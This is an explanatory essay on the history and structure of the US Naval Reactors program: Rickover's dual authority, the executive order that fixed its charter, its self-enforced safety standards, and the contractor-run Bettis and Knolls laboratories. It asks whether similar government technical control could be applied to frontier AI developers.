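# Naval Reactors: government technical control over contractor-run laboratories, and whether it could work for AI

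## What Naval Reactors is and how it began

Naval Reactors is the US government office in charge of nuclear propulsion for the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, from the first research on a reactor to its disposal. It is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and Congress has written its charter into law. The wider program it runs, which includes private companies, is called the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program. Hyman Rickover, a naval engineering officer, built the office in the late 1940s and led it until 1982. Private companies have always done most of the designing and building. They run the two government-owned laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls in Schenectady, New York, and they make the components and build the ships.

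In 1980 the Washington headquarters had only 359 people, including clerks and accountants, according to *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990). With some help from seventeen field offices, they directed thousands of engineers on company payrolls and answered for the reactors of an entire fleet. The officials at Naval Reactors made the technical decisions themselves. Governments that hire companies for difficult technical work often rely on the companies' judgment instead, because the companies have the engineers. A government that paid frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to work for a public project would face the same problem.

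Duncan, who wrote the main history, was a government historian with a desk inside Rickover's offices, and Edward Beach, the retired submarine captain who wrote the foreword, warned readers of the book's "special point of view". Duncan's staff counts are probably reliable, but his praise needs more care.

### How a reactor drives a ship

A naval reactor supplies heat to a steam engine. The reactor's core holds uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom gives off heat and more neutrons, which split other atoms. Engineers call a reactor "critical" when this chain reaction sustains itself. Control rods absorb neutrons, so operators start the reaction by pulling the rods out of the core and stop it by pushing them back in.

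A power reactor needs a coolant to control its temperature, a moderator to slow the neutrons so that fission continues, and something to carry the heat to where it can do work. Duncan explains that ordinary water can do all three in a well-designed plant. American naval plants are pressurized-water reactors. Pumps push water through the core in a closed, welded loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The hot water runs through a steam generator, where its heat crosses a watertight wall and boils the water in a second loop at lower pressure. The steam spins the turbines that turn the propellers and the turbines that make electricity, then condenses and flows back to the steam generator. Water becomes radioactive as it passes through the core, so engineers use two loops to keep that water away from the turbines.

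The shielding that protects the crew from the reactor is the heaviest single item in the plant, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, so a smaller reactor also reduces the weight of shielding a good deal. But a small core needs highly enriched uranium, which has a far higher share of easily split atoms than natural uranium, and in the late 1940s the United States was putting most of its supply into weapons.

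No step in the cycle uses air, so a submarine can run on it while fully submerged. A diesel engine needs oxygen, so a diesel submarine had to run on the surface, or just below it with a breathing pipe called a snorkel, and switch to batteries when it went deep. The *Tang* class, the best American design of 1948, could make about 10 knots deep under water for about an hour. In practice, diesel boats spent less than 15 percent of their steaming time fully submerged. By the late 1960s, nuclear boats were covering about 40,000 miles a year, some 90 percent of it under water.

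Fuel is also no longer much of a constraint. The first submarine core lasted about 62,000 miles, and the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) puts the endurance of current cores at more than a million. A Virginia-class attack submarine's reactor plant should last the ship's planned 33 years without refueling, and the length of a submerged patrol now depends mainly on how much food the crew can carry. Aircraft carriers gain less dramatically, but they can sustain high speed without accompanying tankers and carry aircraft fuel in the space their own fuel would have taken.

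### From Oak Ridge to the *Nautilus*

The idea of a nuclear submarine predates Naval Reactors. In late 1945, Philip Abelson of the Naval Research Laboratory wrote a report that took the plans of an advanced German submarine and replaced its machinery with a reactor. The Navy filed the report away. Its leaders were more interested in putting atomic bombs on aircraft carriers than in atomic engines.

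In April 1946 the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb, invited companies and government agencies to send engineers to its laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to help design a power reactor. The Navy sent five officers and three civilians. Vice Admiral Earle Mills sent Captain Rickover as the senior officer in place of Captain Harry Burris, who had been due to lead the group. Construction of the helium-cooled reactor never began, but the naval group learned reactor technology at Oak Ridge and later supplied the core staff of Rickover's headquarters.

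Rickover was then 46. He had come to the United States from Poland at six, graduated from the Naval Academy in 1922 and taken a master's degree in electrical engineering. During the war he ran the electrical section of the Bureau of Ships, which designed and maintained the Navy's vessels. The section grew from 23 people in 1938 to 343 by May 1945. Most sections of the bureau left design to field offices and only administered contracts, but Rickover's kept control of its technical work. It worked with its contractors to develop cable that would not leak water from a flooded compartment into a dry one. It also found a component material that gave off poisonous gas in a fire, and developed a substitute. Duncan traces the administrative methods of Naval Reactors to this period. If Duncan is right, the methods did not depend on anything peculiar to reactors, since they were first used for cables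 and circuit breakers. It is harder to tell whether they depended on Rickover, because he ran both the electrical section and Naval Reactors.

Back in Washington, Rickover had to win responsibility for nuclear propulsion, which the Navy had given to another captain, A. G. Mumma. He also had to win support for reactors over a rival technology. German engineers had already sent submarines to sea with an engine that drew its oxygen from hydrogen peroxide, and a developed American version was expected to reach 25 knots under water for about six hours. A reactor was expected to do far better, but nobody had built one that could propel anything. According to *Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power* (Clare, 2026), Rickover drafted a letter stating that the Navy should pursue a nuclear submarine by the mid-1950s, and Fleet Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Navy's senior officer, signed it on December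 5, 1947.

The Navy could not act on the letter alone, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had given reactor work to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. On August 4, 1948, the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch, known as Code 390, inside the Bureau of Ships with Rickover at its head, and he soon held a matching post in the commission. He ruled at the start that engineering, not science, would lead the program, and that he and his engineers, not the contractors, would make the technical decisions.

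The biggest early decision concerned the coolant. Argonne National Laboratory, a commission laboratory outside Chicago, compared three:

- Gas carried heat poorly, so the reactor and the equipment around it took up too much room.
- Liquid sodium carried heat very well and allowed a compact core, but it reacts with air, and practically every piece of machinery would have needed fresh development.
- Water was only moderately good at carrying heat, and it gave weaker steam than modern turbines could use. Industry, however, had decades of experience in making equipment for it.

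The commission and the Navy put their main effort into a water-cooled reactor, with Westinghouse doing the detailed design at Bettis. General Electric worked on a sodium-cooled reactor at Knolls as a second line of development. Even the water-cooled reactor needed new materials. The designers wanted zirconium around the fuel because it absorbs few neutrons, but natural zirconium is mixed with hafnium, which absorbs many. Chemists had separated the two only on an experimental scale. Clare notes that Rickover refused to make just enough zirconium for the first reactors. He had industry work out large-scale production immediately, to supply a fleet that had not yet been built.

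The program first built a full-scale prototype of the submarine's propulsion plant on land. Its builders packed the machinery into a section of submarine hull in the Idaho desert, with a tank of water around the hull to imitate the way the sea scatters neutrons back. Spreading the machinery out would have made testing and repairs easier, but the cramped layout would expose mistakes before anyone repeated them in the submarine. The prototype went critical at the end of March 1953 and produced power on May 31. Rickover had already started design and purchasing for the submarine's own plant in 1951, because waiting for the prototype would have delayed the submarine by about two years.

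The choice of shipyard affected how much control Rickover had. The Navy's own yard at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, knew how to build submarines, but its managers answered to the regular chain of command in the Bureau of Ships. Electric Boat, a private yard in Groton, Connecticut, could put its nuclear work under Rickover's direction. In this case, a contractor was easier for him to direct than another part of the Navy.

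President Truman laid the keel of the *Nautilus* at Groton in June 1952. As the reactor and its shielding grew, the design went from a fairly conventional boat of about 2,000 tons to one of more than 3,000. Commander Eugene Wilkinson took the ship to sea on January 17, 1955, less than six and a half years after the creation of Code 390, and signaled "Underway on nuclear power." The U.S. Naval Institute's history puts the cost at roughly $200 million. By 1967 the Navy had 74 nuclear submarines at sea. The Idaho prototype remained for decades after it had served its purpose, and Naval Reactors stayed responsible for it. *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (Houston, 2026), the current director's testimony to the Senate, reports that the Department of Energy has cleared the site.

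### The parts of the program today

| Part | Who employs the staff | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, Washington | Government | Sets standards and specifications; makes all major technical decisions |
| Field offices | Government | Watch the work at laboratories, prototypes, shipyards and main contractors |
| Naval Nuclear Laboratory: Bettis, Knolls, the Kesselring prototype site in New York and a facility in Idaho | Fluor Marine Propulsion, the management contractor | Designs and tests reactors, supports ships at sea, examines used fuel |
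| Component purchasing | Bechtel Plant Machinery | Buys major components and checks their quality |
| Component makers | Many private companies | Make the heavy parts, which take four to eight years |
| Shipyards | Two private companies and the Navy | The private yards build the ships; all six overhaul and refuel them |
| Schools and training plants | Mainly the Navy | Train everyone who operates a reactor |
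| Fleet | Navy | Runs the ships |

The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* lists the decisions that headquarters keeps for itself: design, procurement, operations, maintenance, training and logistics. These cover almost every row of the table. The laboratories design a plant to headquarters' standards, the purchasing contractor orders the parts, and a shipyard installs them. Sailors train for about six months in a classroom and another six on a working reactor before they run the plant. Crews send technical questions to the laboratories throughout a ship's life, and engineers in Idaho cut up used cores to check the designers' predictions.

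At each stage, Naval Reactors has field representatives at the laboratory, shipyard or plant who report directly to the director. In 1980 the office overseeing Bettis had 68 people and the one overseeing Knolls had 61, so the total number of officials involved is higher than the 359 in Washington, though not by enough to resolve the puzzle. The laboratory contractor also keeps its own staff at all six shipyards, according to the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, so it helps to monitor other contractors' work.

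At the end of 2024, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program had 77 nuclear-powered ships in service: 48 attack submarines, 14 ballistic-missile submarines, 4 guided-missile submarines, and 11 aircraft carriers. It had 97 reactors in operation and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Its ships had steamed 177 million miles. *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Williams, 2026) reports that the total had passed 179 million by July 2026. The program reports no reactor accident in all that time.

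Bettis and Knolls together employ nearly 8,000 people. The six shipyards employ about 70,000, but that figure appears to cover their whole workforce, not only the people who work on reactors. The program describes its headquarters as "small" without giving a number. Duncan's figure of 359 is therefore only a guide to its rough size, and today's number may be quite different.

### Which features mattered

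People have long wondered whether others could copy Naval Reactors. Hewlett and Duncan began their official history, *Nuclear Navy* (1974), partly because they suspected that Rickover had a "magic formula" for developing reactors that others might use if somebody could write it down. They also saw that this would be difficult, because neither Rickover nor his staff had managed to define it.

Duncan later listed reasons for the organization's strength, though he said no such list could be complete. It had one leader from the beginning, who brought two decades of practical engineering experience to the job. He had the backing of two agencies and, above all, of Congress, and he picked and trained his own people. The times were also favorable.

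A legislature could write some of these features into law. It could appoint one director to two departments, let that director reject a contractor's design, and fund inspectors who report only to the director. It could not legislate someone like Rickover, or the three decades he had to build his staff and his friendships in Congress. It also could not count on a technology as settled as the pressurized-water reactor, whose basic principles were no longer in doubt by the end of 1957. Which of these features gave the government control over the companies it paid, and could a government reproduce them for companies that build AI?

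## Dual authority: one director in two departments

Under dual authority, one person holds posts in two government departments, each with its own money and legal powers. Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission from 1949. The arrangement began as a way to break a deadlock between them, and only later became a principle people wanted to preserve.

### How Rickover came to hold both posts

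The Navy first asked to share authority with the commission in an independent organization. The commission wanted sole responsibility for anything involving nuclear power and offered to accept a liaison officer instead. The commission's chairman expected that officer to be Solberg, a tactful admiral who had worked with atomic energy officials for years (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974, *Nuclear Navy 1946-1962*). But the Navy moved Solberg to another job in June 1948, and in July Admiral Mills, head of the Bureau of Ships, gave the assignment to Rickover.

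A week later the commission rejected the Navy's proposal that General Electric start developing a submarine reactor. Rickover drafted a letter for Mills to sign, which said there was "no reasonable hope" of getting a submarine in time by the commission's methods and that the Navy would hire companies itself if the commission did not act. Within two days Rickover had also obtained signatures on papers taking the complaint to the Secretary of Defense. Donald Carpenter, chair of the committee linking the commission with the armed services, worked out a compromise, and in December the commission signed a contract with Westinghouse. Early in 1949 Rickover's group became the naval reactors branch of the commission's new reactor division.

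Neither post was senior. Rickover was a Navy captain in charge of one branch of a research division. He was also a branch chief in the commission under Lawrence Hafstad, a physicist who oversaw many other reactors. The posts were useful because they carried different powers. The commission had legal responsibility for reactor development, the money to develop a propulsion plant, and the contracts with the laboratories. The Navy decided which ships it needed, obtained the money to build them, and supplied the crews.

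Rickover could write a letter for Hafstad's signature asking the Navy to do something, and then draft the Navy's agreement for Mills to sign. Hewlett and Duncan note that getting the signatures often took weeks of persuasion. But he knew what each agency was planning, and he put together a staff that neither agency would have paid for alone.

Rickover could also respond to a refusal from one agency by going through the other. In 1951 the commission gave a study of an aircraft carrier reactor to a different group because Hafstad feared that Rickover would simply enlarge the submarine design. Rickover pressed for a formal military requirement, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, issued one that November. Hafstad gave him the project early in 1952.

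The commission post was just as useful against the Navy, because it gave Rickover influence over naval careers that his naval rank did not. By the mid-1960s there were too many nuclear ships for headquarters to keep examining their crews. As an engineering officer, Rickover had no naval authority over officers at sea, but as a commission official he had a duty to ensure that reactors had safe operators. According to Duncan, Rickover's aide William Wegner used that duty as grounds for setting up examining boards of nuclear-trained fleet officers. Rickover chose every member and received a copy of every report. He had used the same argument to justify interviewing each officer who wanted to enter the nuclear program.

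### Congress as the third support

Holding two posts did not exempt Rickover from the Navy's promotion rules. He had been a captain since 1942, and by July 1952 two selection boards had passed him over for rear admiral, so he would have to retire on June 30, 1953. Rear Admiral Homer Wallin, chief of the Bureau of Ships, told Congress that several other engineering captains could do the job. He suggested that Rickover retire and return to the same post as a retired captain. Rickover thought this would undermine his authority just as the Navy was starting to build more nuclear submarines.

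Rickover's staff sought help from Congress. In February 1953 they helped prepare material that Congressman Sidney Yates read into the record, and Yates introduced a bill to put civilians on selection boards. Senator Henry Jackson, who had got to know Rickover on a trip to watch nuclear tests in the Pacific, took up the case in the Senate. On February 26 the Senate Armed Services Committee announced that it would hold up the promotions of 39 other captains while it investigated the selection system.

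The Secretary of the Navy gave way and called a special board to keep some engineering captains on active duty for another year. He required the board to include a captain with experience in atomic propulsion among those it kept. The regular board in July also had to choose a captain with that experience. Its engineering members still refused to choose Rickover, so the majority for him came from officers outside the engineering branch.

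The committee stepped in a month before the Idaho prototype first went critical and almost two years before the *Nautilus* sailed. Congress therefore protected Rickover in 1953 for what it expected him to achieve. This matters to anyone who hopes to copy the arrangement, because his later record cannot explain that protection.

Rickover's most important allies sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a committee of both houses that oversaw the commission. Congress got him promoted to vice admiral in 1958 and stopped the Navy from retiring him in January 1964, when its regulations required him to retire. From then on he needed a new appointment every two years. He became a full admiral in December 1973, again because Congress insisted. When Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and moved the program first to a temporary successor agency and then to the Department of Energy, it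 wrote into both laws that the program would stay under civilian control. Duncan presents this as protection from the military, which Rickover had good reason to want even though he was an admiral.

### The charter that replaced him

In late 1981 Navy Secretary John Lehman announced that Rickover, who was about to turn 82, would not be reappointed, for "actuarial" reasons. His last presidential waiver of the retirement age expired on January 31, 1982, according to The New York Review of Books. There was no obvious successor. Beach, in his foreword to Duncan's book, accuses Rickover of getting rid of each possible successor as soon as one emerged. The Navy and the Department of Energy agreed on Admiral Kinnaird McKee as his replacement, a submarine commander whom Rickover had once selected for the program.

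McKee took over on February 1, the day that Executive Order 12344 came into effect. President Reagan's order, which the Reagan Library (1982) publishes in full, gives its purpose as preserving the program's existing structure, policies and practices. Its first four sections deal with the director:

- The program has two units, one in each department, and the same person must head both.
- The director may be a civilian or a naval officer, active or retired, but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion.
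- Both secretaries need the President's approval for the appointment. The term is eight years, and the secretaries can shorten or extend it only if they agree.
- A naval officer in the job is nominated for the rank of admiral. A civilian's pay is settled at appointment.

The experience requirement helped keep the office technical. It also meant that for many years almost any qualified naval candidate would be someone Rickover had trained or approved.

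The remaining sections set out the director's powers in each department. Many powers are listed for both, so that neither department can claim a subject belongs to the other.

| Subject | Department of Energy post | Navy post |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories and prototypes | Direct supervision of Bettis, Knolls, the prototypes and the facility that examines used fuel | No matching clause |
| Propulsion plants | Everything from research to disposal | The same list, as part of all technical aspects of the work |
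| Safety | Sets and enforces standards for reactors, radiation, workers and the public | The same |
| Training | Includes training at the prototypes | Includes the Navy's nuclear power schools |
| Personnel | Helps choose and assign people who supervise, operate or maintain the plants, and must agree to the choice | The same, but only for government personnel |
| Access | Secretary of Energy and other senior officials | Secretary of the Navy and other senior officials; reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations |

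The order requires the director's "concurrence" in personnel assignments, which amounts to a veto. The Navy clause covers only government personnel, but the Energy clause has no such limit, so its wording seems to give the director a say over contractors' employees too. Direct supervision of the laboratories also comes only from the Energy post. A director with only the Navy post would therefore have much less control over the companies.

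A president can normally cancel an earlier president's executive order by signing a new one. Congress prevented this for the Naval Reactors order on October 19, 1984, with Public Law 98-525, which kept the order's provisions in force "until changed by law". The provision later became section 2511 of Title 50 (U.S. Code, 2012). In December 2025 Congress repealed section 2511 and put the same rule in section 6102 of Title 10. Some official descriptions of the program still cite the old number.

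Public Law 106-65, passed in October 1999, created the National Nuclear Security Administration inside the Department of Energy and placed both Naval Reactors and the weapons laboratories in it. Under section 2406 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the director of Naval Reactors automatically becomes one of the agency's deputy administrators. The director reports to the Secretary of Energy through the agency's Administrator but keeps direct access to the Secretary. The 1982 order stays in force, and the U.S. Code's *Administrator for Nuclear Security* section excludes the functions that the order gives to Naval Reactors from the Administrator's authority.

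The charter seems to have worked as a way of handing over power. McKee promised Congress that he would not lower standards, and two years later nearly all the senior engineers Rickover had chosen were still there. This is fairly weak evidence that the order's wording mattered, since the same people might have stayed and worked the same way without it. The 1984 and 1999 laws probably mattered more as Rickover's allies left Congress.

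### Do two masters mean none?

When a director answers to two departments, neither may have real control. Each can assume that the other is supervising the director, and the director can use the demands of one to get around the other. Beach calls Rickover "a law unto himself", and the history of his two posts gives the charge some support.

Rickover thought that the usual alternative, dividing responsibility among several officials, was worse. In May 1979 he told a House subcommittee that responsibility for nuclear power could not be split between one man in the commission and another in the Navy, or between one commission official who ran the program and another who ran its laboratories. He argued that if several people shared responsibility, nobody would be responsible when something went wrong.

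This is a good argument for having one director, but it leaves open who can correct that director. Funding was a partial check on Rickover, because the commission could pay to develop a reactor but only the Navy could get the funds for a ship to put it in. He and his advisers were also wary of starting fights they could not win. Still, the Navy failed to retire him in 1953 and again in 1964, and he left only in 1982.

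The order fixed some of this, since no director can now stay for three decades unless both secretaries keep extending the term. During the eight-year term, however, the director is in one way more secure than Rickover was after 1964, when his tenure would have ended if nobody had renewed it. A secretary who has lost confidence in the director today must persuade the other secretary to agree to a removal. This protects bad directors as much as those who refuse to cut corners.

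### Judging its own safety

The order makes the same person responsible for building reactors, running them and enforcing the safety rules. A commercial nuclear plant has to satisfy a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The U.S. Code's *Restriction on licensing requirement for certain defense activities and facilities* (2025), which dates from a 1980 act, bars spending federal funds on having the Commission license the Department of Energy's defense activities or facilities. The restriction concerns the Department of Energy, so it does not by itself cover the Navy's ships. For those, the order gives the director the power to set and enforce the standards.

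A test run in June 1953 shows why this might worry an outsider. Engineers at the Idaho prototype planned to run it at full power for 24 hours, long enough for the physicists' measurements. Rickover ordered 100 hours and had the crew plot the plant's progress on a chart of the North Atlantic, as if it were a ship. After about 60 hours, the generators began to have problems, the nuclear instruments became erratic and a large coolant pump started making strange noises. Rickover, by then back in Washington, refused every request to shut down, and the run continued until the plotted course reached Ireland.

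Hewlett and Duncan defend the decision, writing that the reactor itself was working well and that the people who wanted to stop were worried about damage to the steam machinery. Hewlett and Duncan may well be right, but the man who most wanted an impressive demonstration also decided whether it was safe to go on.

One reply is that outsiders do check the work. Rickover told the House subcommittee in 1979 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, its panel of expert advisers, independently reviewed aspects of the program. These reviews are the best answer to the objection, because they could find a weakness before it caused an accident. But Duncan's summary of the testimony mentions them in only one sentence, leaving unclear which aspects the reviewers saw and whether Rickover ever had to change anything as a result. Advice from a panel is also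 a weaker check than a license that a regulator can withhold.

Other outside checks concern the environment. The Environmental Protection Agency and state and local governments survey the waters around ships and bases, and the Department of Energy reports that they have found no discernible effect on radioactivity. Federal and state officials also inspect the laboratory and prototype sites under pollution laws. Such surveys can detect a release after it has happened but are much less likely to reveal a poor design or a badly trained crew.

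Rickover also had a strong personal reason to be careful. Beach thought that even a small accident would have given Rickover's enemies an excuse to remove him. This argument is persuasive for accidents that everyone would notice, but less so for slow or uncertain harm, where the office holds most of the records.

The Portsmouth Naval Shipyard became one such case. In February 1978 the *Boston Globe* published findings by Thomas Najarian, a blood specialist who had been investigating deaths among the yard's nuclear workers. He estimated that 22 had died of leukemia, where he would have expected five. Rickover testified that the yard had strict controls and that exposures were far below the national limit. Later that year an anti-nuclear group obtained an inspection report that Rickover had signed two months before his testimony. The report severely criticized radiation control at the yard.

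According to Duncan, the yard met federal rules and Rickover was holding it to a higher standard. Najarian could not confirm his first findings when he saw fuller Navy records, and in December 1980 two federal health agencies reported no link between radiation exposure and deaths at the yard. The episode suggests that Naval Reactors could criticize its own program harshly, but that Congress could not count on hearing the criticism, since the report reached the public through an activist group.

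Naval Reactors kept its safety reports to itself partly for secrecy, because reactor designs reveal a good deal about what a warship can do. But Rickover's methods evidently did not require this. Naval Reactors also directed Shippingport, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania, where reports followed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedures and were open to the public.

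## Contractor operation: the firms that ran Bettis and Knolls

The director of Naval Reactors supervises Bettis and Knolls directly, but almost everyone who works there is a company employee. Both are government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories. The government owns the site and equipment, and a company, called the management contractor, staffs and runs the laboratory for a fee. The Manhattan Project used this arrangement to make bomb materials, and most of the Energy Department's laboratories still use it.

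### Who owns, employs, decides and pays

The Energy Department owns the naval laboratories' sites, and Fluor Marine Propulsion, the operator since 2018, employs the people who work there. Hiring and training have long been the contractor's job, but Naval Reactors has had a say over individual employees since the early 1950s. In *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959*, an account of the early research, former submarine commander Bovey reports that Naval Reactors assessed laboratory staff and demanded the replacement of anyone it found lacking in ability or dedication.

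Headquarters makes the major technical decisions, but only a contracting officer can change the contract. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, the 2018 contract with Fluor, no one else in the government, including headquarters engineers, may accept work that falls short of the requirements, waive a requirement or change a term.

The government pays the costs of the work and adds a fee. The contractor, Fluor Marine Propulsion, is a subsidiary that exists only to hold this business, so it might have little money of its own if something went wrong. The government therefore obtained a guarantee of performance from the parent, Fluor Corporation. The parent also had to name one official with sole corporate authority over the contractor's performance, and it named Tom D'Agostino, who had earlier run the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that houses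 Naval Reactors. The biggest risk is a nuclear accident, and it falls mainly on the government. Under the Energy Department's nuclear indemnity, which is part of the contract, the government covers the public's claims up to a legal limit.

### From Westinghouse and General Electric to Fluor

| From | Bettis | Knolls |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | Westinghouse | General Electric |
| 1993 | Westinghouse | Martin Marietta, which became part of Lockheed Martin in 1995 |
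| Late 1990s | Bechtel | Lockheed Martin |
| February 2009 | Bechtel | Bechtel |
| October 2018 | Fluor | Fluor |

Bettis began as a naval project. Westinghouse bought the land, Pittsburgh's first airfield, and started work there in 1948, according to the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory*. By the late 1950s the laboratory had about 5,300 employees, including 1,300 scientists and engineers.

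General Electric had its own plans for Knolls. After the war, the government needed a company to run its plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. Bovey writes that General Electric agreed in exchange for the government's promise of a nuclear development laboratory at Schenectady, where the company had its main works. In 1946 the company's scientists began designing a sodium-cooled breeder, a reactor that makes more fissionable material than it burns. The Manhattan Project also approved a paper study of a liquid-metal-cooled reactor for a destroyer, but the company was mainly interested in the breeder.

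On April 12, 1950, Knolls became a laboratory for Naval Reactors. By then its breeder reactor looked unlikely to produce as much new fuel as the designers had hoped. The submarine reactor also used sodium, so the engineers could apply some of what they had learned from the breeder. Even so, the naval program took until about 1955 to absorb the whole laboratory.

General Electric had bargained for its laboratory, but the government paid for the research and could move it to another subject. The case is useful evidence of what government ownership allows, but it would be more convincing if the breeder reactor had been going well, because the company would then have had more reason to resist.

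At the end of the 1950s, however, the program added a third, smaller laboratory at Windsor, Connecticut, which was owned by its operator, Combustion Engineering, rather than by the government.

General Electric left Knolls in 1993, when it sold its aerospace business to Martin Marietta. Defense Daily's *DoE Consolidates Bettis, Knoll Contracts Under Bechtel* dates Lockheed Martin's operation of Knolls from that year, though Lockheed Martin did not exist until a 1995 merger. Knolls therefore got its first new operator in more than four decades through a corporate sale, not because Naval Reactors had picked a better one.

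In September 2008 the Energy Department and the Navy hired a single new subsidiary, Bechtel Marine Propulsion Corporation, to run both laboratories under five-year contracts worth $6 billion. Bechtel already ran Bettis, and Bechtel (2008) announced that the new subsidiary would take over both sites on February 1, 2009, after a four-month transition. In 2018 Bechtel lost both laboratories to Fluor Marine Propulsion. In *Naval Reactors awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion, LLC* (2018), NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, described a full and open competition for contracts worth about $30 billion over ten years. Crews (2018) reported in *Fluor Wins Potential $13B US Naval Nuclear Propulsion Support Contract* that the Navy contract drew only two offers.

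With two serious bidders, the government can replace an operator but doesn't have much choice. After losing the laboratories, Bechtel stayed in the program through another subsidiary, which still buys the major reactor components.

### A very small fee

Because Naval Reactors belongs to two departments, its laboratory contractor has two contracts. The Energy Department contract is worth about $17 billion over ten years and the Navy contract up to $13.07 billion, if the government exercises every option. The government has exercised the options on the Energy Department contract, which Defense and Munitions' *Naval Nuclear Laboratory* reports was extended through 2028.

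The Navy adds money to its contract through modifications. Obando (2026), in *Fluor subsidiary nabs $2.4B Navy nuclear contract*, reports one of $2.41 billion on October 23, 2026. Pittsburgh accounts for 47 percent of the work, Schenectady for 45 percent and Idaho Falls for 8 percent. An earlier modification, listed in the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts for June 2, 2026* (2026), was worth $1.03 billion and divided the work the same way. The Navy committed about $233 million of that at once, mostly from its operations and shipbuilding budgets, with only $50,000 from its research budget. This is only one notice, but it fits the old pattern in which the Navy paid for ships and the civilian agency paid for reactor development.

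Both modifications are "cost-plus-fixed-fee", meaning the government reimburses the company's allowable costs and adds a fee agreed in advance. A company can raise its profit by spending less on the work under a fixed-price contract, or by spending more if its fee is a percentage of actual costs. A fixed fee removes both incentives, but it also gives the company little direct reason to be efficient.

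The fee on the Energy Department contract is low, at about 0.3 percent of expected costs. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* of October 2019 set it at $5,315,107 for the first year and $5,159,304 for the second. The department expected to spend $8.5 billion over the first five years, an average of $1.7 billion a year. Each year's fee is the result of a formula in the contract, reduced by a "proposed fee discount factor" of 50 percent. The word "proposed" suggests that Fluor offered the discount when it bid. Fluor also earns a separate fee on the Navy contract.

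Fluor also risks little by accepting such a fee. The government owns the buildings, reimburses the payroll and covers most of the accident risk. Fluor must warn the Energy Department if the money is about to run out. Once the remaining funds can cover only existing bills, it must stop making new commitments, and the contract treats the work as terminated for the government's convenience unless the two sides agree otherwise. A company that had to bring its own equipment, designs and capital would probably want far more than 0.3 percent.

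### What a new operator changed

The handover from Bechtel to Fluor took about three months. The Energy Department estimated its cost at $250,000, about what it expected to spend on the laboratories every 80 minutes. NAVSEA said the transition would provide stability for the workforce, and the contract papers suggest that very little changed. The first amendment to Fluor's contract, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* of September 2018, still offered guards who failed their medical examinations a place in the "BMPC Medical Disqualification Disability Pay Plan", which carried the initials of Bechtel's subsidiary.

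The same papers show that the government set personnel rules in great detail. They allow a paid meal break of 25 minutes for certain night-shift workers in Idaho, cap the budget for long-service awards at $250,000 a year, and require a contracting officer's approval for some severance payments of more than three weeks' pay. Under rules this detailed, an operator could not have changed much about daily life at the laboratories.

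Bechtel had also adopted much of Naval Reactors' culture. Its staff diversity plan, part of the U.S. Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* (2015), lists Naval Reactors' core values beside Bechtel's own. "Formality and discipline", "technical excellence" and "personal ownership and responsibility" appear in both lists, with small differences in wording. A diversity plan is weak evidence of engineering culture, and companies often flatter their customers in such documents. Still, the overlap suggests that the culture came from Naval Reactors and would survive a change of contractor.

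The suppliers also stayed. In fiscal 2020 Fluor expected to have $833.7 million of Energy Department money for subcontracts. About a third was going to a few established suppliers, including the shipbuilders Electric Boat and Huntington Ingalls and the reactor manufacturer BWX Technologies. Fluor could open only the remaining $550.5 million to competition.

The 2009 merger probably mattered more than the 2018 handover. From 1950 until 2009, headquarters dealt with a different company at each laboratory and could compare their work and costs. Bechtel then promoted a "One Company" approach, and in fiscal 2014 it combined the two sites' diversity boards. The laboratories kept separate staff rulebooks until at least 2015, with 52 pages for Bettis and 108 for Knolls. Fluor's contract has a single set of staff rules for both laboratories.

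The two laboratories still divide the design work. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*, Bettis leads on the reactor plant for the Ford-class aircraft carriers, while Knolls leads on the Virginia-class attack submarines and Columbia-class ballistic-missile submarines. Headquarters can therefore still ask engineers at one laboratory to check a design from the other, but both groups now work for the same company.

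The contracts suggest that the government could change companies without losing the people who knew how to do the work, though they can't show whether the designs got better or worse under a new operator. A company still supplies senior managers, a corporate guarantee, and a way to hire engineers outside the civil service's rules on pay and recruitment. But Fluor appears to contribute much less than Westinghouse did when it had to build up a laboratory and find out how to make a reactor for a ship.

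### What Westinghouse and General Electric gained

Besides earning a fee, the first two companies learned reactor engineering at the government's expense. In fiscal 1958 Naval Reactors had about $100 million for research and development, and nearly 90 percent of its research money came through the commission. Most of the work took place at Bettis and Knolls.

Some of the benefits went to the whole industry. Naval Reactors and Oak Ridge opened the Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology in March 1950, and by 1956 it had trained more than 100 people from Naval Reactors, the Navy and their contractors. Bovey credits the school with eventually supplying hundreds of engineers to the nuclear power industry. Naval Reactors also sponsored handbooks on liquid metals, zirconium, shielding, corrosion and reactor physics. Rickover wanted university researchers to read and improve on them, and he boasted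 that they had become the standard American works on their subjects.

Competitors could also read the published handbooks, which limited what Westinghouse and General Electric could keep to themselves. The two firms had a more private advantage in their staff, who had already used such data to build working machinery.

Another shared benefit was that zirconium became cheap enough for any company to put around its fuel. In 1948 American industry produced about 86 pounds of it, at $135 to $235 a pound. By 1955 the commission had five-year contracts with three producers for a total of 2.2 million pounds a year, at $4.80 to $8 a pound.

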